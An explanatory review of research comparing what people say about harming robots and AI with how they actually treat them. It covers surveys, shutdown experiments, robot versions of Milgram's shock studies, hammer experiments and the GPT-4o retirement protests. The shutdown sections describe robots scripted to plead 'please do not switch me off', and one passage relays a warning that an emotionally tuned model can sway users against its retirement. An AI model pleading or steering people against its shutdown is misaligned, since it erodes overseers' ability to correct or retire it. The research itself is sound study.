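# What people say about harming robots and AI, and what they do

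## How stated concern and treatment are measured and compared

Research on harm to robots and AI measures people's stated views and their behavior, which often differ. Pollsters and psychologists ask people whether it would be wrong to harm a machine, or whether a machine could suffer. Other researchers, many in human-robot interaction, give people a chance to switch off, hit, cheat or insult a machine and record what they do.

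In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans how much different things can feel pleasure and pain, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. Yet people hesitate before switching off a robot, and Christoph Bartneck and colleagues found in 2007 that they hesitate more if the robot is agreeable. These findings aren't enough to conclude that people don't believe their own answers, because they come from different people facing different machines eighteen years apart, and a belief about what a thing can feel is different from a view about how to treat it.

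Stated concern is what a person says, in a survey or interview, about whether it is wrong to harm a machine or whether its interests count. Treatment is what researchers observe a person do to or for a machine, such as switching it off, hitting it, insulting it, paying to spare it or defending it. Some people treat machines more harshly than their stated concern would suggest, and others more gently.

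### Asking people

The most direct method is to ask how wrong the harm would be. Ladak and colleagues showed each participant 13 entities, drawn at random from a list of 26 that mixed AIs with things like a plate, a river, an ant and an adult human. Each came with a picture and a two-sentence description. Participants then answered, from 0 to 100, how morally wrong it would be for someone to harm the entity and how far it deserves moral concern. The average of those two answers measures moral patiency. (A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and whose interests count for their own sake.)

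The AIs scored low. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, got 18, and Jennie, a robot puppy for companionship, got the highest AI score at 36. An adult human got 95, and every AI scored below an ant. A rock scored 12, so respondents apparently give a few points of moral concern to anything on the list, and the Roomba's 18 shows less concern than it seems to. Some respondents may also not have had the machine's own interests in mind. The Tesla Full Self-Driving car outscored ChatGPT on moral patiency, perhaps because some respondents were thinking about a wrecked car.

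The rock comparison comes from a different instrument, the mind perception scale. Heather Gray and colleagues popularized it in 2007 with a survey about 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. They found that people judge a mind on two dimensions, agency (making plans, acting on them and controlling oneself) and experience (feelings such as pain, pleasure and fear). Their respondents credited the robot with about as much experience as a dead person. Ladak and colleagues used four of the questions, two for each dimension. The Roomba scored 5 on experience, Jennie 17 and an adult human 97, while ChatGPT's score did not differ reliably from that of a rock or a hard drive. The AIs scored higher on agency. Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored 39, which was not reliably below a toddler's score.

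Among the AIs, experience ratings predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as agency ratings did, so people seem to connect feeling with moral concern. But the connection is somewhat loose even in these ratings, which don't measure how people treat machines. ChatGPT tied with the rock on feeling but scored higher on moral patiency.

Absolute ratings like these reveal little about which machines people would put first. To measure that, *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) used a conjoint experiment, a market research method for estimating how much each feature of a product affects buyers' choices. Each of the 1,163 US participants saw 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings and had to pick the being in each pair that it would be more morally wrong to harm. A table described each being by seven of 11 possible features, whose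 levels varied at random. This random variation lets the researchers isolate the effect of one feature, averaged over all the others.

All 11 features affected participants' choices. Participants were 24 percentage points more likely to pick a being that acts on moral judgments "to a great extent" than one that does so "not at all". Expressing emotions raised the likelihood by 22 points, having a human-like body rather than no body by 16, and trying to avoid damage by 12. The researchers suspect that people see AI as threatening and extend concern on condition that it shows good intentions. However, the choices show only which beings people prefer, because even a participant who thinks that nobody could ever wrong a machine had to pick one of two beings, 13 times over. The results would look much the same whether a population cared a great deal about AI or hardly cared.

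The best series on the general public's level of concern is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the nonprofit Sentience Institute has run on nationally representative US samples since 2021. *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026) reports the newest wave. In it, 64% agree that sentient AIs deserve respect, down from 75% in 2021, and 51% support welfare standards to protect them, down from 59%. But 85% want AI to be subservient to humans, and 69% would ban the creation of sentient AI.

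The word "sentient" matters a lot in those questions, because only 17% of Americans think that any current AI is sentient, about the same as five years earlier. The 64% figure therefore describes what people think they would owe to a kind of machine that few of them believe exists yet, rather than what they think they owe to today's chatbots.

Support also shrinks as the proposed protection gets more specific. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey, 1,061 US adults rated how far the law should protect the welfare of nine groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sentient AI averaged 50, about twice the protection respondents thought it had at the time (24), just above corporations (48) and well below non-human animals (73). When asked about particular legal powers, only 33% thought that sentient AI includes any "persons" whose interests the law should protect, and 35% would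 let it bring a lawsuit in at least some cases.

The rock study, the conjoint experiment and the legal survey all recruited through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Prolific users and a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people. The Prolific users knew more about AI and expressed less moral concern for it. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI accounted for only about 4% of the gap in concern, so researchers can't easily correct for it by reweighting. The Prolific studies therefore probably underestimate public concern somewhat, but comparisons within one sample, such as between a Roomba and a rock, should be less affected.

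### Observing what they do

Treatment is harder to record than stated concern. The simplest measure is compliance, or whether a participant switches off or strikes a machine when an experimenter tells them to. But people do many things just because an experimenter asked. A participant may hit a robot despite feeling bad for it because they would feel worse about spoiling the experiment, or may refuse because they have guessed that the study is about refusing. Psychologists call this a demand effect, meaning that participants do or say what they think the experimenter wants, and it can push the results either way.

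Hesitation time, the seconds between the instruction and the start of the act, can reflect reluctance in people who eventually comply. Surprise, confusion and looking for the switch also lengthen it. A hesitation of twelve seconds, for example, means very little without a comparison group that faces the same robot and switch and differs only in the factor being studied.

Other designs let participants earn more money by harming or cheating an AI. The amount they give up to avoid doing so shows how much sparing it is worth to them, at least when a few dollars are at stake. Chatbot logs also record how people treat an AI, often when they thought nobody was watching, which weakens the demand effect considerably. Someone still has to decide which messages count as abuse, and a curious user testing a chatbot's limits may type the same words as an angry one.

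The last measure is intervention, or whether a bystander steps in when somebody else mistreats a robot. Silence is hard to interpret, since a person may be indifferent to the robot or may just not want to confront a stranger. Researchers mostly have to stage the mistreatment, because people rarely see it in ordinary life. In the nationally representative half of the 2024 AIMS comparison, 4% of respondents had directly witnessed robot abuse, and 13% had seen it in a gif or other visual media.

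A hypothetical choice, an answer about what one would do in an imagined situation, counts as a statement, not as behavior. Studies often describe such answers in the language of behavior. A participant who reads about a runaway train and ticks "sacrifice the robot" is recorded as willing to sacrifice robots, though no robot was present and the participant had nothing to lose. Ladak, Harris and Anthis say that their experiment tests hypothetical preferences rather than real behavior. They point to the privacy paradox, the finding that people report preferences for privacy that their online behavior doesn't match. Imagined choices may still predict real ones, but researchers have to observe real choices to find out.

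People's reports of their own conduct and feelings also count as stated concern. Ladak and colleagues mention users of the companion chatbot Replika who said they felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app. The guilt they reported is stated concern, while the deletion is a fairly drastic form of treatment. A researcher who had only the interviews would form quite a different picture of these users from one who had only the deletion logs.

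The media equation theory predicts that people will often treat machines more gently than their beliefs about them would suggest. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass named the theory in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. They argued that people apply social rules to computers and other media without thinking, much as they do with each other. Saying "please" and "thank you" to a voice assistant is an everyday example. Researchers also call the idea "computers are social actors".

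*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this social response from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. It describes anthropomorphism as intentional and the social response as an unconscious reaction, with evolutionary roots, to anything that gives off social cues. If that is right, a person can sincerely say that a machine feels nothing and be polite to it a minute later. The paper also notes evidence that the response may develop with repeated exposure to a technology and may depend on how novel the technology is. A pause in front of a robot in 2007 therefore may not predict how people treat chatbots after years of daily use.

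### Matching the question to the act

The classic warning about attitude surveys comes from a study of prejudice against Chinese people in the United States, published by the sociologist Richard LaPiere in 1934. In the early 1930s, when such prejudice was widespread, LaPiere travelled across the country with a young Chinese couple. They called at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later he wrote to the establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than nine in ten said no.

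People usually tell this story to show that talk is cheap. The letter and the visit differed in other ways, however. Whoever answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk. The letter asked about a whole category of people in the abstract, while the desk clerk saw two courteous travellers with luggage and a white companion, and would have had to refuse them to their faces. (It is also worth noticing the direction of the gap. These proprietors behaved better than they said they would.)

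Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein turned that kind of objection into a principle in a 1977 review of research on attitudes and behavior. They argued that attitudes and behaviors each involve an action toward a target, and sometimes a particular context and time. Attitudes predict behavior well when the two match, especially in target and action, and poorly when they don't. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard demonstrated this in 1979. Women's attitude to birth control in general barely correlated with whether they used the pill over the next two years (about 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their attitude to using the pill during those two years correlated with their use of it at 0.57.

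Most surveys about AI are a bad match for most experiments because the two often involve different targets. A survey may ask about "sentient AIs", while the experiment uses a small plastic robot. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported that Americans expressed the most concern for digital copies of human brains and for human-like robots, and the least for AI characters in video games. A single measure of concern for "AI" therefore averages over things that people rank quite differently. The description also matters. In four vignette experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues found that describing an AI as sentient raised moral consideration for AI more than describing it as autonomous did.

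It is just as unclear which actions count as harm. Ladak, Harris and Anthis asked 20 additional people what they had understood by "harm" in the conjoint task, and most took it broadly, as any sort of physical or psychological damage. One answer ranged from injury to "mental violence". Switching off a robot might not count as harm in that sense, so a participant who says harming robots is wrong and then switches one off isn't necessarily being inconsistent. A matched question would be whether it is wrong to switch off this particular robot after it has asked you not to.

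A broad attitude can predict how people behave overall, across many occasions, even when it doesn't predict any single act very well. But an experiment with a robot typically records only one act on one occasion.

### Comparing averages, people and beliefs

Even if the question matches the act, the easiest way to compare them, using group averages, can be badly misleading.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say beforehand that harming a machine is wrong, and that 50 of the 100 harm it when given the chance. Between 10 and 50 people harmed the machine despite saying it was wrong. The number can't be higher than 50 because only 50 people harmed the machine, and it can't be lower than 10 because only 40 people hadn't called it wrong. The same averages therefore fit very different groups of people.

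| Said "wrong" and harmed | Said "wrong" and spared | Did not say "wrong" and harmed | Did not say "wrong" and spared | Correlation between saying "wrong" and harming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 | +0.82 |

In the top row, stated concern predicts treatment very well. Everyone who had not called the act wrong went ahead, and five in six of those who had called it wrong held back. In the middle row it has no predictive value, because half of each group did harm. In the bottom row the relationship is reversed, and the only people who harmed the machine had said that doing so was wrong. A newspaper could report all three rows as "60% say it's wrong, 50% do it anyway". Both percentages would be correct, but they don't justify the "anyway", because they don't show how many of the people who called the act wrong went on to do it.

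What the averages do fix is a net figure. In every row, the people who acted more harshly than they spoke outnumber those who spared the machine without having called harm wrong by exactly 10. That could mean 10 people against none or 50 against 40. (And the second group may not be at odds with itself at all. One can decline to kick something without thinking that kicking it would be immoral.)

To tell the rows apart, a researcher has to question and observe the same people, then correlate each person's answer with that person's act. The order matters, because people who have just called harm wrong may hold back to look consistent, and people questioned afterwards may adjust their principles to fit what they did. If all 100 people obey the instruction to harm the machine, their acts don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. The averages still show the gap, since 60 of the 100 acted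 against their stated view. A wide gap therefore doesn't show that concern fails to predict treatment, and a study can find a strong correlation even in a group where most people treated the machine worse than their answers implied.

Setting ChatGPT's rock-like score against people's reluctance to switch off a robot compares a belief, that the thing cannot feel, with an act of restraint. The two conflict only if people also think the capacity to feel is the sole reason to treat anything well, and most do not seem to. Participants in the 975-person study rated Jennie, the robot puppy, as slightly more capable of feeling than a river, but gave the river far more moral patiency.

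## Switching off a robot that asks to stay on

People switch machines off every day, and hardly anyone would call that harm. But if a machine asks to stay on, switching it off starts to look like overriding somebody's wishes. An experimenter can vary only the request and count how many people leave the robot on.

### The plea and the button

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiment of this kind at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany and reported it in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*. They recruited 89 people, nearly all students, and analyzed the data from 85 after technical problems spoiled four sessions.

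Participants thought they were helping to test a new algorithm for a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each spent about ten minutes alone with it. They planned a week together, with the participant holding up a card for each day's activity, and then Nao asked questions such as whether the participant preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter claimed to be checking a data transfer on another floor, unable to see or hear the session, and asked participants to ring a bell after each task. The experimenter was actually in a separate room choosing Nao's scripted replies, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz setup. Two cameras filmed the session, supposedly to catch the robot's mistakes.

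Nao was chatty with about half of the participants, in what Horstmann and colleagues call the social interaction. It joked that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and said it was looking forward to its birthday on Saturday. With the other participants, in the functional interaction, Nao stuck to the task, noted "You prefer pizza" and moved on.

At the start, the experimenter had briefly pointed out Nao's on/off button along with a few other functions. After the last task, a voice from the loudspeakers said that saving the data would take a while and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nao stayed silent with 42 participants, but with the other 43 it said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared it would not get light again.

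Of the 43 participants who heard the plea, 13 left the Nao robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea. Without the plea, nearly everyone treated switching the robot off as the natural end of the session, which shows that people were not generally reluctant to do it. The effect itself is more certain than the 30% figure, since a sample of 43 is compatible with anything from about 19% to 45%. Leaving the robot on cost participants nothing, whereas sparing a pleading chatbot costs money in some later experiments.

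The type of conversation made no reliable difference to whether people left the robot on, but it did affect how long those who switched it off took to press the button. On average, they waited 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. The plea added about ten seconds after a functional conversation (14.4 against 4.3) but only about one second after a chatty one (6.2 against 5.1).

Horstmann and colleagues had instead expected people to find it harder to switch off a robot that had been friendly to them. They attribute the result to surprise, because a machine that had only recorded answers suddenly talked about being scared, and people needed a moment to make sense of it. Their other measures fit this explanation. Participants liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards but didn't hesitate longer. So hesitation time here probably reflects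 puzzlement at least as much as sympathy. The 14.4-second average also comes from only about 14 people, whose times varied so much that a few very long pauses could account for much of it.

The reasons people wrote down are more revealing than the timings. Of the 14 who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. One wrote that "as a good human" you don't want to put anything or anyone in fear. Other reasons had little to do with concern for the robot: three people explained that they had simply had a free choice, two were curious whether Nao would keep talking, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one mentioned surprise. Some people gave more than one reason.

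Horstmann and colleagues asked everyone to explain their choice but published only the reasons for leaving the robot on. Some of the 71 people who switched it off may have felt sorry for it too. On a scale from 1 to 101, all 85 participants rated their scruples about switching it off, and the average was 39, though the ratings varied very widely.

### Attitudes to robots and the decision to switch off

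The written reasons are a kind of stated concern, but people gave them after acting. Horstmann and colleagues used the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale to find out whether people's general attitudes affected their reactions. People rate its 14 statements, such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot", from 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (applies completely).

The plea made people with less negative attitudes toward robots take longer to switch the robot off, but made no significant difference to people with strongly negative attitudes. Based on the published regression, the plea added roughly nine seconds for someone whose negative-attitude score was one standard deviation below average, and roughly one second for someone one standard deviation above. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that only people without a bias against robots respond to differences in a robot's behavior.

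That claim is too strong, because the analysis covers only people who pressed the button. It leaves out the 13 who heard the plea and left Nao on, the people who responded to it most. The paper did not test whether negative attitudes made people less likely to leave the robot on, though later researchers have sometimes cited it as if it did.

The scale is also a poor measure of moral concern because it captures unease about robots. A person can find robots creepy and still think it wrong to torment one, while someone who loves gadgets may see robots only as gadgets. Horstmann and colleagues similarly suggest that technology enthusiasts paused because they were curious what the robot would do next. Nobody asked participants whether switching Nao off, the act being studied, was wrong.

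Participants also disagreed about what the loudspeaker had told them. Asked to rate the sentence from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), they averaged 2.9, and their answers varied more than if they had been spread evenly over the five options. Many evidently heard a polite instruction, and for them, pressing the button was partly doing what the experimenter wanted. Thirty percent refused, but more might have done so if everyone had understood that they were free to choose.

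### When the experimenter gives an instruction

An earlier robot pleaded for much more, but people still switched it off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people at the Eindhoven University of Technology play the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a talking robot with a cat-like face. (The title comes from the song the computer HAL sings as an astronaut shuts it down in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.) Participants read in the instructions that they would have to switch iCat off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

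After eight minutes the experimenter told participants by walkie-talkie to switch iCat off, and the robot began to beg. They had to turn a dial to do it. The robot's speech slowed down as they turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back. All 38 people in the final analysis turned it all the way.

Participants were alone with the robot, nobody pushed them after the one instruction, and they could have left it on. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* wrongly reported that an observing scientist had forced them to switch it off. Bartneck told the magazine that "the robots of today do not care".

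Bartneck and colleagues had iCat give either good or bad advice during the game, in either an agreeable or a disagreeable manner. Participants took 34.5 seconds to switch off the clever, agreeable version and 11.8 seconds to switch off the stupid, disagreeable one. Bartneck and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that people saw the better robot as more alive, but they also consider that the robot might just have seemed more expensive. Each version had only 8 or 11 participants, and the researchers warn readers to treat the results with great care.

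Those 34.5 seconds can't be compared directly with the 14.4 from Duisburg because the two studies measured different intervals. The Eindhoven study timed people from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off", which included the time they spent listening to the robot beg. The Duisburg study timed them from the end of the plea until they first pushed the button. Every iCat in Eindhoven begged, so that study also can't show how much of the delay the begging caused.

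The refusals are easier to compare. Nobody refused to erase iCat, while 13 people refused to switch off Nao. Permanent erasure sounds worse than being switched off temporarily, so if participants had mainly been weighing the harm to the robot, one would expect more refusals for iCat. The obvious explanation is that the Eindhoven participants were told to erase iCat, while the Duisburg participants were only offered the chance to switch Nao off. But the experiments also differed in robot, country and decade, and the Eindhoven participants had known from the start how the session would end.

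The closest study to a replication of the Duisburg experiment weakens that explanation. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 Hungarian students in advance to turn Nao off once they had finished a task with it. As each student was about to do so, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) left it on. This share did not differ significantly between those who had worked as the robot's equal, supervised it or only talked to it.

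The result is close to Duisburg's 30% partly because of who was counted. The 35 include people who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it, and according to the paper's description of the procedure, they then turned it off. Asking for directions is a much weaker act than refusing. Since every participant heard the plea, it is also unclear how many would have stopped to check without it. Still, a third of these students did not simply carry out a plain instruction, so an instruction alone can't guarantee the unanimity seen in Eindhoven.

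Őrsi and colleagues measured attitudes among all participants, including those who left the robot on. People who turned Nao off and people who didn't had similarly negative attitudes to robots (p = 0.39). After trying several regression models, the researchers settled on one in which people with more negative attitudes were more likely to switch the robot off. In the same model, people who felt more tension at the plea, and less comfort with the robot generally, were more likely to leave it on. Nothing was significant in the first and fullest model, so these results need testing on a new sample. If the result about tension holds up, some people spare a robot because it makes them tense. Őrsi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these participants froze or gave in to a machine that sounded frightened.

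In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*, Briggs and Scheutz reported in 2012 that a robot's spoken protests and displays of distress can change how people act, so the effect does not depend on the off switch. In a 2019 experiment by Nicolas Spatola, which Őrsi and colleagues summarize, people who regard the mind as separate from the body were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. That result comes closer than the unease scale to linking a person's views about machine minds with how that person treats a machine. Spatola gave no simple count of how many people switched the robot off.

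### How the shutdown looks

People can feel uneasy about switching off a robot even if it doesn't speak. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students in Israel sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm, with no face or voice, moved as if it were following their work. A researcher then asked them to switch it off to "prevent overheating". For half the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, which is how robots normally shut down. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors stopped.

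After the collapse, 17 of 20 participants described the movement with words like "lifeless" or "dying". After the slow fold, 3 of 20 described it negatively, and most of the rest said something like "going to sleep". The wording alone doesn't prove much, since people also say that a phone has died, but the participants' feelings differed too. Of the 14 people in each group who talked about their reaction, 11 were negative about the collapse and 10 were positive about the fold.

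Oberlender and Erel found that the same robot arm, losing power in the same harmless way, could strike people as tragic or soothing depending on how it moved for a few seconds. The experiment can't show whether people are reluctant to switch off a robot, because participants saw the movement only after they had pressed the switch, and the researchers didn't measure hesitation or refusal.

Participants rated the folding arm as more lifelike than the collapsing one (3.1 against 2.7 on a five-point scale), yet they found its shutdown much less upsetting. This is puzzling if, as Bartneck and colleagues think, switching off a robot is uncomfortable because people see it as alive. But participants gave these ratings after the shutdown, so the collapsed arm may have seemed less lifelike simply because they had just watched it go limp.

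### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, users pleaded with OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, a language model that had been the default in ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7 and removed it for most users. At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests that followed were larger.

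Protesting on a machine's behalf would count as a gentle form of treatment that takes fairly little effort, but these protests may not have been on the machine's behalf.

The language often suggests that they were. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. One user mourned "Hugh", their "best AI friend", and wished for a chance to say goodbye. Another wrote "We all want to live". But many of the posts that sound most like pleas for the model's life are about the user's own life. In the post quoted in Lai's title, the user asks OpenAI not to kill GPT-4o because no other model "still feels human", which describes what it is like to talk to. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a 2025 study of reactions in Japanese and English, includes a similar comment from a Japanese user: "That bond is gone. I cried all morning."

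Lai found attachment to the model as a companion in about 27% of posts and dependence on it for work and other practical purposes in about 13%. Posts that explicitly complained about losing the choice of model were twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (31% against 15%). They meant users' right to a say in which model they talked to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) likewise interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment. It also relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, much as a scripted plea led some people to leave the Nao robot on.

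We can't tell from Lai's figures how many people cared about GPT-4o for its own sake, because none of the ten codes covers the model's interests. A post about the model's suffering would have been left uncounted or coded as companionship. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, using 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights.

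Wu also sorted the posts by what they demanded. The "Rights and Welfare" category, which covers claims about the moral status and ethical treatment of AI, made up 12% of the posts that demanded anything, or about 6% of all posts with enough text to interpret. The category also covers humans and users, so the share of posts that spoke up for the model itself is probably smaller. These figures are rough because a language model coded the posts, Wu has not yet checked its coding of demands against human judgment, and a post that mainly demanded something else could mention the model's welfare without being counted in the category.

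When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, ordinary users lost access to it, but the model kept running. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use it through the company's programming interface. OpenAI withdrew the latest version from that interface a few days later but kept an older one from November 2024. This might have given some comfort to someone worried about the model's survival, but not to someone missing a companion. Some users responded by building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. A copy gives its maker somebody to talk to again, but it is hard to see how it helps the original.

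The users' own loss is therefore a better explanation of most posts than concern for the model. But the users may also be concerned for the model, since people who mourn a human friend talk mostly about how much they miss them, even when they cared about the friend. A clearer test would be to ask the protesters whether they would want GPT-4o to keep running if they could never talk to it again.

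## Hitting and destroying robots on instruction

Giving a robot electric shocks until it begs, or breaking it with a hammer, looks much more like harm than switching it off, which normally leaves it intact. In the main experiments, an experimenter told people to shock or break a robot and usually pressed anyone who held back. Nearly everyone complied, including many who said afterwards that they hadn't wanted to.

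### Electric shocks for a robot

This research is modeled on experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the 1960s. Milgram told participants that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. Each participant tested a "learner" on word pairs and was told to give him an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but protested more and more desperately. If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on. In the best-known version, participants could hear the learner but not see him, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

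In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with a Lego robot as the learner. They told 20 students and employees of Eindhoven University of Technology that the robot had a new learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. Participants sat facing the robot, taught it 20 word combinations and raised the voltage by 15 volts after each shock. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and spoke lines based on Milgram's script, such as "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage". The experimenter had told participants to continue even if the robot refused, and urged anyone who wanted to stop to go on, up to three times.

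All 20 participants went to 450 volts. Bartneck and colleagues write that participants "showed compassion for the robot" but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to keep them going. They don't say how many people showed compassion or how they showed it, so the experiment is much better evidence of compliance than of discomfort.

Bartneck and colleagues compared their results with Milgram's "Proximity" version, in which the learner sat in the same room as the participant, as the robot did. In Milgram's version, 40% of participants gave the maximum shock, and the average final shock was 315 volts. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans, which would limit the media equation.

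The difference is too large to be chance. Even with only 20 participants, a true compliance rate below about 83% would be unlikely to produce this result. But the comparison is between Americans in the 1960s and people at a Dutch university four decades later. Milgram's participants also thought they were hurting a man, while nobody asked the Eindhoven participants whether they thought the robot could be hurt. If they assumed it couldn't, they may have seen little reason to stop.

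Universal obedience has also occurred with human victims. Milgram ran around 30 versions of his experiment, and obedience ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the version, according to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018). The details of the situation can evidently change the result as much as the choice of victim does. In *Exploring the Abuse of Robots* (2008), Bartneck and Hu also raise a possible ceiling effect, since participants might have gone even further if the machine had allowed it.

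### Electric shocks for a virtual woman

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) found more variation when the learner was a computer-generated woman. The 34 participants at University College London knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. In a virtual reality room, 23 of them saw and heard her, life-sized. She complained of discomfort, demanded to stop and at one point told the participant not to listen to the experimenter. The other 11 saw her only during the introductions and then read her answers as text, without any protests.

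All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks, compared with 17 of the 23 who saw and heard her. (Bartneck and Hu report 17 of 20, which overstates obedience.) Slater and colleagues had run virtual reality studies with hundreds of people since the early 1990s, and only a handful had withdrawn before this study, all because of simulator sickness.

The London experimenter told hesitant participants that they could stop whenever they wanted, whereas the Eindhoven experimenter pressed them to continue. That difference alone could explain why more participants withdrew in London, so the comparison doesn't establish that people spare a virtual woman more readily than a Lego robot.

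When Slater and colleagues asked participants whether they had wanted to stop before the end, 12 of the 23 who saw and heard the woman said yes or had actually stopped, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. All of them put it down to negative feelings about what was happening. Since six had withdrawn, the other six had wanted to stop and gave every shock anyway. That is about a third of the 17 who completed the experiment, and their wish to stop is invisible in the count of shocks. (Five of the 12 knew Milgram's study well, which may have affected how they acted or what they said.)

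Near the end, the virtual woman stopped answering. Participants had been told to treat silence as a wrong answer and give a shock. Those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before saying the answer was wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and one person waited 78 seconds. Eight read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did.

Slater and colleagues see this as an attempt to put off the shock. That is plausible, especially since this group's skin conductance and heart rate also indicated more stress. But the visible woman had sometimes paused and looked around before answering earlier questions, as if she was thinking, so some participants may have waited because they expected an answer.

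Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues looked for signs of concern that don't depend on waiting. They tested Milgram's explanation of obedience, the "agentic state", in which people become so absorbed in carrying out an authority's demands that they lose sight of the victim. They put 40 male students through a similar virtual experiment, with a male learner, and measured how loudly they read out the correct answer compared with the other words. Stressing the correct answer gave the learner a hint.

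The correct word appeared in capital letters, so people might have stressed it anyway. A control group of 20 men, who read the same lists with no learner present, said it about 4 decibels louder than the other words. The students giving shocks said it about 6 to 7 decibels louder, depending on the group. The estimates are fairly imprecise, and the researchers recruited the control group later, from somewhat older men. Still, the result suggests that participants were trying to help the learner while they shocked him. Of the 40 participants, 34 gave every shock. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues conclude that people obeyed even though they still cared about the learner.

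Before the experiment, the researchers also had half the students write about what is good about science and the other half about being a student. Those who had written about science probably waited longer before the last two shocks but reported a smaller rise in stress. If both measured concern for the learner, one would expect them to rise together. The researchers suggest that helping the learner relieved these students' stress, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

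### Hammers, mallets and backstories

After the robot shock experiment, Bartneck and others wanted an act that was harder to dismiss. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) asked 25 industrial design students to kill a Crawling Microbug, a cheap little robot that crawls toward light. The students first guided it with a flashlight for three minutes, believing they were testing software for evolving intelligent robots. Whatever the robot did, a laptop then reported that it had not become intelligent enough. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and said to kill the robot immediately, before it passed on its genes. If the student hesitated, the experimenter said that killing it was absolutely necessary for the study.

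Bartneck and colleagues mention no refusals, and they couldn't test more people because the participants had destroyed all the robots. Several students objected as they did it or afterwards. One called the robot "innocent", and another said "I didn't like to kill the poor boy". Almost all those on the usable recordings giggled or laughed. That might look callous, but Milgram's participants often laughed too, and one of them described it as a reaction to having to hurt somebody. Bartneck and Hu think that the students were likewise relieving tension. (Being handed a hammer to stop a toy from reproducing is also quite funny.)

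The researchers had made some of the robots worse at following the light, to see whether people would treat a more intelligent robot more gently. On average, the students hit these "stupid" robots 9.6 times and the "smart" ones 3.4 times. The lower number isn't clear evidence of restraint, because students had to keep going until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so fewer blows could mean harder blows. Some students struck once with great force, which the researchers suggest may have been a mercy killing, while others began with light taps and increased the force. So it isn't clear whether a reluctant person would hit the robot more or less often.

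A camera failure also prevented the researchers from measuring hesitation. In their later paper, Bartneck and Hu consider whether the better robot seemed more alive or just more expensive, the same two explanations that arose for iCat. They present the first explanation as speculation.

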